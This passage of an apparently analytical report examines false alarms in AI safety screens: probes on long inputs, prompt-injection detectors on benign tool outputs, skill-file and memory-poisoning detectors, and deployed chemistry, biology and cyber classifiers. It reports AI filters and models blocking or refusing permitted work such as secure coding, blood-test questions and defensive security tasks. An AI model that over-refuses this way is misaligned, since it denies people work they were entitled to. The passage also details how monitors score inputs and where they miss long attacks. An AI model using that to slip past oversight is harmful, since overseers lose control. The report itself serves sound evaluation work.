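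These filters detect offensive comments, while many input screens detect requests for harmful help, so the rates don't directly apply to those screens. HaloGuard, for example, is designed to allow an insult that asks for nothing harmful. There seems to be no published false positive rate for African American English on a current input screen.

Sabadin and colleagues' own tests compare languages instead of English dialects. They ran five open moderation systems on matched hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system distinguished hateful from harmless sentences less well than individual native speakers did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. HaloGuard's training data also has a gap for Hindi in Latin letters, because its developers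 told the translation models to write Hindi only in its own script.

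## Code, long inputs and tool outputs

Coding assistants often receive whole repositories along with a question, and AI agents read whatever their tools return, such as database records, web pages and confirmation messages. These inputs differ from typical chat messages in length and format, and either difference can cause false alarms in a screen whose baseline is mostly short prose.

### Why length matters

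Many screens compute a score for each token and flag the input if the highest score is above the threshold. Suppose each token of a harmless input has a probability p of scoring too high, independently of the others. For an input of n tokens:

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the probability of a false alarm is 0.1% for an input of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000. The longer input is no more suspicious per token, but it has 900 times as many chances to cross the threshold.

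Real tokens aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share a context, so high scores tend to cluster, and the rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. But a long input may also contain new material that scores higher than the short inputs did. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

Averaging the scores over all tokens avoids the problem but dilutes real signals. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the screen flags any input with an average above 0. A 1,000-token prompt with a 300-token harmful passage averages 0.8, so the screen flags it. If the same passage is in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

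### Coding requests with 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues measured both effects in their work on the Gemini probes. They took real coding requests, stripped of personal information, and had Gemini name GitHub repositories with related content. They then added code from those with permissive licences before or after each request until the prompt was close to the model's length limit. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built long attack prompts in much the same way.

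All the thresholds were set using short inputs, and every probe in the table except the last was trained only on short inputs. A "head" is a set of learned weights that gives each token its own score.

| Probe | How it combines token scores | FPR, short coding requests | FPR, lengthened requests | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
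| Attention | Weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Linear, moving average | Highest value of a short moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax | Sum of each head's highest score | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | Sum of each head's highest score | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window | Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
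| Attention, trained on long inputs | Weighted average over all tokens | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless requests. Each head contributes its own maximum, and all 20 maxima tend to rise as the text gets longer, so the total can cross the threshold even if no single token looks very suspicious. Under the length formula, the number of independent tokens would have to grow about 150-fold to raise the false-positive rate from 1.12% to 82.14%. For the MultiMax probe with fewer heads, the required growth is less than 35-fold. Both probes scored the same prompts, so the effect of length depends heavily on the probe's design.

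The two probes that average over the whole input tend to miss attacks rather than raise false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write in one passage that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs and missed most of the attacks.

Raising the threshold helps only partly. Kramár and colleagues also chose thresholds using a lower penalty for missed attacks. The 20-head probe then flagged 23.40% of the lengthened requests, which is still far too many. The rolling-window probe flagged only 0.37%, but it missed 9.96% of long attacks, up from 3.03%.

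The test included only 812 lengthened requests, so the rolling-window probe's 1.23% rate comes from ten false alarms, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.7% to 2.3%. The added text was also open-source code, whereas real long inputs include log files, private code and old conversations.

The test also does not separate the effect of length from that of the added material. *LongGuard* (2026), a benchmark for harm that screens miss in long inputs, separates the two by surrounding a harmful passage with neutral text in one version and repeating the passage to the same length in another. A similar test for false alarms could compare a harmless request padded with code to one repeated to the same length.

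### The rolling window

The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

s(x) = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), where j runs over the ten tokens ending at position t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its learned weight. A single high-scoring token usually has less effect because its neighbours lower the average. A harmful phrase can still produce a high average, and text thousands of tokens away cannot lower it.

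A simplified calculation shows why this helps so much. Suppose harmless token scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 4.75 gives each token a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged, which produces the 59% rate for 900,000 tokens. A plain average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a screen with a threshold of 2 on that average would flag about 0.01% of harmless inputs of the same length. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens have related scores and some tokens get much more weight than others.

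Smoothing does not always work this well. The linear probe with a moving average, which gives half the weight to the newest token, still went from 1.01% to 13.55%. It differs from the rolling-window probe in other ways, so its heavier weighting of recent tokens may not be the only reason it did worse.

Training on long inputs is the more direct solution. It reduced the attention probe's misses from 87.88% to 1.34%, with an FPR of 1.17%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. The internal activations for a full set of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe and a design from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite and test programs, both came close to the same result without that cost. The AlphaEvolve design flagged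 1.72% of the lengthened requests and missed 4.76% of the long attacks.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade, in which a probe decides the clear cases and a larger model decides the rest, can correct some of the probe's errors. Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds by first sending every input in a validation set to the larger model. They then let the probe pass the lowest-scoring inputs and flag the highest-scoring ones, a few at a time, working at each step from whichever end adds less error per call avoided. This produces a curve of error against calls to the larger model, from which an operator can choose a point.

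The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage sent Flash about 8% of inputs. It had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. A cheaper cascade still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Flash is also a fairly stable second stage for long inputs, since its own FPR was 0.3% on short coding requests and 0.7% on lengthened ones.

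A cascade still depends on a probe that works well on long inputs. If a harmless request scores above the upper threshold, the cascade flags it without running the larger model. If length pushes the score only into the middle band, the larger model can prevent the false alarm, but it has to process up to a million tokens. A shift towards long inputs could therefore raise the operator's costs considerably even if the final FPR hardly changed.

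### Long coding sessions with few false alarms

Long inputs don't have to cause many false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for one of its models. The probe scores every token of a session, including the model's replies, so it covers more than an input screen does. On 3,217 benign coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, it flagged 0.56% when its threshold was set to flag 5% of benign validation sessions, and 0.09% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

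The validation sessions were deliberately difficult, which helps explain why the rates were so far below budget. The same 5% setting flagged 5.73% of 750 short, harmless cybersecurity requests, ten times the rate for the coding sessions. For this probe, sensitive subjects were a much bigger problem than long inputs.

The training method may also have helped. The data included conversations of up to 221,000 tokens, with a median of about 18,600, so long text was part of the baseline. Alfano and colleagues labelled separate passages within each conversation and gave the highest-scoring tokens in a passage the most weight in the training error. In a harmless passage, training therefore lowers the scores that are most likely to cause a false alarm.

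The probe also carries information forward from earlier tokens. An attention probe trained on the same kind of labels flagged 1.62% of the coding sessions, so the design made some difference. The study doesn't establish how much of the low rate came from the design, the training data or the ordinary subject matter of the sessions.

Another approach is to require more evidence before flagging. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and take the mean of the eight highest windows. This gives an isolated peak less influence during training. They also penalise uneven scores in benign training examples. At a 1% false positive rate, the method raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to earlier probes of this type.

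However, the windows start one token apart, so a single high-scoring token can raise the scores of all eight, and the method doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. He and colleagues fixed the FPR at 1% on each test set, so the improvement is in detection. They didn't measure how the FPR would change if inputs became longer.

### Reference texts of the wrong length

Length can also affect screens that don't use a maximum. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a screen that compares a new prompt's internal features with those of reference examples. The features of a text's last token change systematically as the text gets longer, because the model combines information from more tokens. A long prompt can therefore be far from short reference prompts even if its subject is familiar. Adding long examples to the reference set would address this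 mismatch.

Shortening the input can also remove the text that the screen needs to check. In one test in this audit, a 256-token limit cut the question and answer from every input over 1,000 tokens because they came after a long passage. Such a screen might raise few false alarms only because it never processes the relevant text.

Very short pieces of text can cause false alarms too. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on harmless extracts from the middle of legal contracts, starting at two tokens and increasing the length. Prompt Guard 1's flag rate fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Two other detectors flagged more as the extracts grew, and flagged nearly everything by 16 to 24 tokens. Most detectors flagged almost nothing at any length. If a screen cuts documents into fixed-size pieces, the last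 piece may be short enough to cause a false alarm in a detector like Prompt Guard 1.

### Harmless tool outputs

An agent's tool outputs are often short, but they can look very different from ordinary prose. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on outputs from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo has tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without attacks or a language model, so every output was benign.

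This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. The table gives results for nine of the detectors at their default thresholds. "Ordinary text" is a mixture of software README files, business emails and educational web pages. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one of its outputs.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
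|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
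| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The detector JasperLS had the highest rate, 93.1% on τ-bench, but it also flagged 99.9% of ordinary text, so its result is weak evidence about tool outputs in particular. ProtectAI v2 is a much better example of distribution shift. It flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so an operator who tested it on prose would have had little reason to expect its rates on tool outputs.

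In one banking task, the user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard scores this output 1.00, the maximum. The tool has already changed the password by then, so if the screen drops the message, the agent has no confirmation of the change. Liu describes this output as typical of the false alarms, which contained no instructions.

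The detectors ranked fairly similarly by FPR on the two benchmarks, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings, but the rates themselves were less consistent. Prismor's FPR was about seven times as high on τ-bench as on AgentDojo, and Prompt Guard 1's was less than a sixth as high. Results from one agent can therefore help an operator choose which detectors to try, but they are a poor estimate of the FPR for another agent.

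Both environments are simulations with synthetic data, and real tool outputs are often longer and messier, so the absolute rates could be higher or lower in deployment.

### How false alarms add up over a task

The arithmetic for long inputs also applies to a series of tool outputs. If a task has m outputs and the errors are independent, the probability that the screen blocks it is:

P(task blocked) = 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵐ

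AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average. The formula predicts that ProtectAI v2, with an FPR of 30.1%, would block about 71% of tasks, close to the measured 69.1%.

The prediction is usually somewhat too high. It gives about 74% for Prompt Guard 1 on AgentDojo, against a measured 53.6%, and 92% for ProtectAI v2 on τ-bench, against 80.3%. One reason is that false alarms can cluster, for example if one tool's outputs always look suspicious to a detector, and a second false alarm in the same task doesn't block another task. The number of outputs also varies between tasks, so the expected share of blocked tasks is lower than if every task had the average number.

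Longer tasks need a much lower FPR per output. If errors are independent, an FPR of 1% would block about 63% of tasks with 100 outputs. To keep blocked tasks at 1%, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%. Having a person review each flagged output instead of stopping the task would make errors less damaging, but could still cause many interruptions.

### Changing only the format

Liu also tested whether the markup used for tables, badges and links in README files caused false alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the original files, but 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. ProtectAI v2's rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

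AgentDojo's outputs are in YAML, a format that labels each value with a key such as "message" or "date". In a set of outputs built for comparing attacks with benign text, removing the keys lowered PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its detection rate (73.1% to 74.3%). The keys accounted for most of the false alarms in this set. This fits Shire and Kim's earlier finding that wrapping difficult benign prompts in JSON raised their detector's FPR.

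Metadata can have an even larger effect. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each input. With the label "other", it flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo outputs and 85.6% of τ-bench outputs. When Liu changed the label to "tool_result", these rates fell to 10.6% and 4.4%. An operator who used the wrong label could easily mistake the resulting false alarms for a change in traffic.

More context doesn't always help. When Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request in a field meant for trusted text, the two rates rose again, to 26.0% for AgentDojo and 69.7% for τ-bench. The documentation doesn't describe this use, so the extra text may have been an unfamiliar input.

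Removing the YAML keys reduced false alarms but didn't make weak detectors useful at a low FPR. With the keys removed and thresholds set to give a 1% FPR, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%, because some benign outputs still scored as high as most attacks.

### Detectors that handled tool outputs well

Horizon-Labs flagged none of the benign AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. With thresholds set to give a 1% FPR, it caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench, so its low FPR did not come from flagging almost nothing. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses, some with planted instructions. Liu found no exact copies of his test attacks in five public datasets that supplied much of this material.

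PIGuard's results on a third benchmark, BIPIA, also suggest that familiar formats reduce false alarms. BIPIA's attacks appear inside emails, tables and answers to coding questions. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of the benign BIPIA inputs in the test, compared with 29.5% of the clean AgentDojo outputs. Memorisation may partly explain the low rate, since 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean coding texts appeared word for word in PIGuard's training data.

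Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The evidence supports this more strongly for detecting attacks than for avoiding false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 and Qualifire Sentinel flagged less than 1% of outputs in both environments, although their documentation doesn't mention training on agent data. Sheltron was trained on agent data but still flagged 10.6% of AgentDojo outputs. Training on tool outputs therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a low FPR. However, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had enough published information about their training data for Liu to check it, so the other detectors may also have been trained on similar text.

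### Skill files for coding agents

Coding agents can also load skill files, which are documents with instructions, code examples and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of task. Harmless skill files often contain shell commands and explain how to handle passwords or access keys, so they share a lot of vocabulary with malicious ones.

In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 1,500 benign skill files from public repositories and 150 handmade malicious ones. ClawVet, which looks for 54 fixed text patterns, flagged 50.4% of the benign files. SkillScanner flagged 17.4% at the severity setting that gave it the best balance of precision and detection. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for both scanners using the test results, which favours the scanners.

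Their own system first searches each file for 530 patterns. Used alone, this step flagged 27.1% of benign files and caught 90.0% of malicious ones. The full system sends the text around each match to a language model for a decision and never blocks a file on a match alone. This lowered the FPR to 1.13% but also reduced the detection rate to 76.9%. Two-thirds of the files had no match, so they needed no call to the language model.

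About 17 false alarms remained on average, mostly from code examples and documentation containing base64, a standard way to write binary data as text. The count ranged from 7 to 24 over three runs because the language model didn't always give the same answer. Yang and colleagues note that the provider may also have updated the model during the three weeks of testing. The FPR could therefore change even if the skill files and the scanner's own code stayed the same.

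### Ordinary use of an agent's memory

Some detectors monitor an agent's actions instead of the text it receives. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied a detector for sessions in which an attacker's instructions in the agent's memory lead it to send information out. In these attacks, the agent usually retrieves something from memory and then sends an email. Harmless tasks can follow the same sequence, as when an agent looks up a deadline and emails it to a team.

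In a preregistered test of 4,160 benign sessions with 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when using memory was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. It flagged every session in which a retrieval came before an email and no others. The rate was slightly lower with five stored facts than with one, although Leong had expected more facts to mean more false alarms. A single retrieval was enough to trigger the detector, so further ones made no difference.

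Models differed greatly in how often they checked their memory first. The FPR was between 76% and 100% for three models that usually did so, and zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But when GPT-4.1 had a tool that searched memory by meaning instead of by exact key, it searched before sending an email in 33 of 40 benign sessions. Replacing the model or its memory tool could therefore greatly increase false alarms even if users' requests stayed the same.

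Leong also tried a stricter rule that flagged a session only if the agent used its memory first and the email went outside the organisation. In a separate test with legitimate messages to clients, suppliers and auditors, this rule still flagged 58 of 129 emails (45%).

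## Specialist science and security requests in deployed filters

Most published tests of input screens use public detectors and collected datasets. Anthropic has also reported how its own filters behave on live traffic. Some of them refuse very few requests on average. The filters flag harmless questions about chemistry, biology and computer security much more often, because professional work in these fields resembles the misuse they are meant to block.

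### Easy and difficult chemistry questions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first of these systems in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's reply as the model writes it. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a constitution, here a list of permitted and restricted topics. The version with the most detailed false-alarm results restricts only one subject, chemical weapons.

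Sharma and colleagues ran this version on exam questions from two public benchmarks. The FPR was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark, and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. A student who moved from the first kind of question to the second would get about 17 times as many false alarms, with no change in purpose.

They suggest that the classifier may not know enough chemistry to recognise a difficult question as harmless. To test this, they compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness to attacks. Larger classifiers generally had a lower FPR on both sets of questions, but robustness was fixed at only 20% here, while the full system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts. The result supports their explanation but doesn't show how large a classifier would need to be to close the gap at a practical threshold.

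The training data may also contribute. One of Sharma and colleagues' examples of a permitted topic is high-school chemistry, which is closer to MMLU than to GPQA. In preliminary work, they reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics that the classifier flagged too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining. The general pool of benign examples came from contractors rather than production traffic, so it may have differed from the requests the classifier received after launch.

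Exam questions differ from what people ask a chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues also took 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The language model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a sample of all traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, about a ninth as much. Some of the chemistry blocks may have been correct, because the researchers describe selecting the conversations by subject, not checking each one for harmful intent.

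The average FPR can stay so low because it weights each type of request by its share of benign requests. If graduate-level chemistry makes up one in a thousand benign requests, an FPR of 26.05% on these requests adds 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. If a university bought the service for its chemistry department and the share rose to 1%, these requests would add 0.26 points, about two-thirds of the whole increase measured on Claude.ai.

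### What the production figures measure

The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. Other versions of the system had much higher rates. An early prototype, tuned mainly to resist attacks, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones had a rate of about 1.74%.

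From December 2025 to January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for the successor system in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without acting on the result. The system escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, or roughly 110 queries for each one it would have refused.

Most of the more than sevenfold fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, happened before Cunningham and colleagues introduced their new design. They present the fall as a large reduction, but they also tested a system of the older type, with separate input and output classifiers, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

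A stricter limit on refusals is one likely reason. Sharma and colleagues had allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on longer WildChat conversations, and up to 5% on single questions. Cunningham and colleagues set the older system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

The units may also differ, since the 0.38% comes from a sample of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries.

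### Calibration at 0.1% and the rates in production

Three of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested were set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and all three refused a smaller share in production, between 0.036% and 0.073%. In the two-stage system, the 0.1% rate applied to the second classifier alone, and the first stage could only reduce refusals.

Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite when they set thresholds on curated instructions. A plausible reason is that WildChat contains a larger share of harmful or suspicious conversations than Claude.ai does. Correct flags would then make up part of the 0.1%, so the threshold would allow a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

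The older system had the same rate on WildChat as a single classifier that judges replies together with their prompts, yet it refused nearly twice as much production traffic. Two filters that match on a calibration set can differ considerably on other traffic, although production traffic may have changed between the measurements.

These are all flag rates, and converting one to an FPR requires a review of the flagged queries. If a filter flags 500 of a million mostly benign queries and 300 of the 500 are harmless, the FPR is about 0.03%. If only 50 are harmless, it is about 0.005%. Measuring the FPR for chemists would still require a separate sample of harmless chemistry queries.

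Filters with the same overall refusal rate can still have different flag rates on particular subjects. In the same work, Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and external classifiers to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. They report that the probe flagged a larger share of benign scientific requests, but they don't say how much larger.

The final system uses such a probe for its first stage, so harmless science questions probably make up a larger share of escalated queries than of all queries. The second stage can correct many of these errors, but the final score is still 55% probe and 45% external classifier, so if the probe rates a chemistry question too highly, the final score also rises.

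OpenAI has also used two-stage screening for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether the content is about biology. A rise in harmless biology questions therefore increases the second stage's workload, even if that stage lets them all through.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public with strict safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system generally sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

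That number is a flag rate for sessions, which can contain many requests. It includes correct flags, and it covers computer security and other subjects that the earlier classifiers did not. It is therefore not comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the earlier system flagged. Counting sessions instead of queries can by itself make the rate much higher. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests would contain a flag.

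Many of the flags on harmless requests were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably benign. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic blocks some requests that look almost safe, mainly because a classifier can't place every request exactly. This margin makes it less likely that a harmful request will get through. It also limits the damage from a partial failure, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless requests. Another reason is that Anthropic wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available without waiting for a more precise classifier.

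In a simplified example, suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for ordinary requests, 1.5 for harmless security work and 3.5 for harmful requests. The operator can lower the threshold to catch more harmful requests, but at any threshold the filter wrongly flags a larger share of harmless security work than of ordinary requests.

| Threshold | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security work flagged | Harmful requests missed |
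|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 12% |
| 1.50 | 7% | 50% | 2% |

The lower threshold catches most of the harmful requests that the higher one missed, but it flags half of the harmless security work and makes the filter more sensitive to benign distribution shift. If the scores of ordinary requests rose by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate on those requests would rise from 1% to about 3% with the higher threshold, and from 7% to about 16% with the lower one.

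### Which blocks count as false alarms

The operator's policy determines whether blocking a harmless request is a false alarm. In a later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. The table lists these categories and shows how blocking harmless work in each one counts under this report's definitions.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | A block of harmless work |
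|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware or ransomware | Block | Follows the policy |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve | Follows the policy |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, security courses | Allow | False alarm |

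Penetration testers look for weaknesses in systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission, but they often can't prove in the text of a request that they have it. Anthropic chose to block this work on Fable 5, so blocking a legitimate tester is a drawback of the policy rather than a classifier error.

The third row is harder to classify. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of these requests but blocks them as a precaution, and it calls blocks of benign prompts in the margin false positives. On that reading, these blocks are false alarms that the company accepted in advance. Anyone reporting a false positive rate for the system would need to state whether it includes them.

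Sharma and colleagues' first system has a similar rule outside the main subject. Its input classifier is instructed to flag every conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of content. A linguistics student who teaches the model a language invented for an assignment could trigger the rule, and the block would follow the policy.

Security researchers complained about Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release. SC Media quoted one critic who said the safeguards rejected tasks as innocuous as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a long-time security specialist, said that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered them. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so that block would be a false alarm even under its policy.

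Anthropic had expected some false alarms. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. The complaints show that false alarms occurred on ordinary work, but we can't estimate a rate from them, because people who had no trouble had little reason to comment.

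### Changes to the filters after launch

The US government imposed export controls on both models three days after their release, following a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response and restored access on 1 July. It warned that the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. False alarms could therefore rise for a programmer whose work did not change between June and July.

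Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone asking about a blood test could lose access to Fable 5 for that question, just like someone asking about a dangerous pathogen.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Most of the expected benefit was for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so professional researchers gained much less.

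Anthropic later described the same update as an 85% reduction in flags on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. This claim is narrower than the first, which covered all biology-related fallbacks. Neither statement includes the starting or final rate. A drop in FPR from 80% to 12% and a drop from 8% to 1.2% would both be 85% reductions.

The security filter changed with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, and about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding assistant. This is partly because the company now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

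Because the policy changed, the 60% reduction is difficult to interpret as a gain in accuracy. If a filter flags 100 requests per day and the operator decides to allow the activity behind 30 of them, the flag rate can fall by 30% without the filter becoming any better at recognising harmless work. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction came from the new policy and how much from a more precise classifier.

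The change also responded to a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The same model with and without the filter

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but they scored 55.8% and 60.9% respectively on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents' technical work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

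According to paddo, the 66 tasks are in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and GPU performance, and none is a security task. If so, the interventions were false alarms on specialist work outside security. Paddo suggests that the GPU and proof code triggered the classifier, which is plausible, but the published scores don't show which tasks it flagged.

The gap of 5.1 points is not the FPR, since the fallback model can still complete some of the flagged tasks. The relation is:

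lost score = share of tasks flagged × loss in success rate on those tasks

If the fallback model were 25 percentage points less likely to complete a flagged task, a loss of 5.1 points would mean the classifier flagged about 20% of tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the 95% range for the loss runs from slightly below zero to more than ten points.

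The comparison's design is still useful because it changes only the safeguards and keeps the model and tasks fixed. The footnote refers to earlier safeguards, so the loss with the released version could be smaller. The measured loss also depends on the scoring rule. On OSWorld 2.0, another benchmark, which tests computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task where the safeguards intervened, so the fallback model couldn't recover any of the loss.

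### Access for verified specialists

Anthropic also offers specialists separate access with fewer blocks. Even a better classifier can't always tell permitted work from an attack, because an authorized penetration test and a criminal attack may begin with the same request. Verifying the person gives the operator information that isn't in the text.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had three tiers of access for security work. Organisations applied with a description of their work and evidence of their identity, and they had to meet security requirements that increased with the tier. Individual researchers could apply only for the Defense Access tier. The company aimed to decide within seven business days. Using the access to serve customers required separate approval.

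People outside the program can use the public models to review code, patch known problems, find flaws in their own source code and sort security alerts. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may still interrupt other work, such as malware analysis. Its earlier list for Fable 5 classed reverse engineering malware as benign. Either the intended policy had changed by October, or the filters still flag this benign work often enough to need a warning.

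A second program gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants when it announced Fable 5.1, and at that time Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded both programs by November, and its new public model, Fable 5.2, kept strong biology and security safeguards.

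In effect, these programs assign different thresholds or policies to different groups. They can greatly reduce blocks for an established security company, but they do little for a student, a hobbyist or a programmer whose graphics code looks suspicious. Such programmers may not realise that they need access to a security program. Verified users can still be blocked when their work falls outside their tier.

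### What studies of overrefusal can show

Other research measures how often language models themselves refuse harmless requests. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts, many of which use a dangerous-sounding word in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench, published by Cui and colleagues in 2024, uses language models to generate such prompts and has about 80,000 in its main set.

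*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses more realistic material, 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests with security-sensitive wording more than twice as often as equivalent requests with neutral wording. This resembles how prompt-injection detectors respond to trigger words, and it makes a similar weakness in security filters more plausible.

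These refusal rates are not FPRs for a separate screen, which may have different training data, a different threshold and a different policy. In the chemistry test by Sharma and colleagues, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of conversations, none of which the model had refused, so a study of the model alone would have missed all of them.

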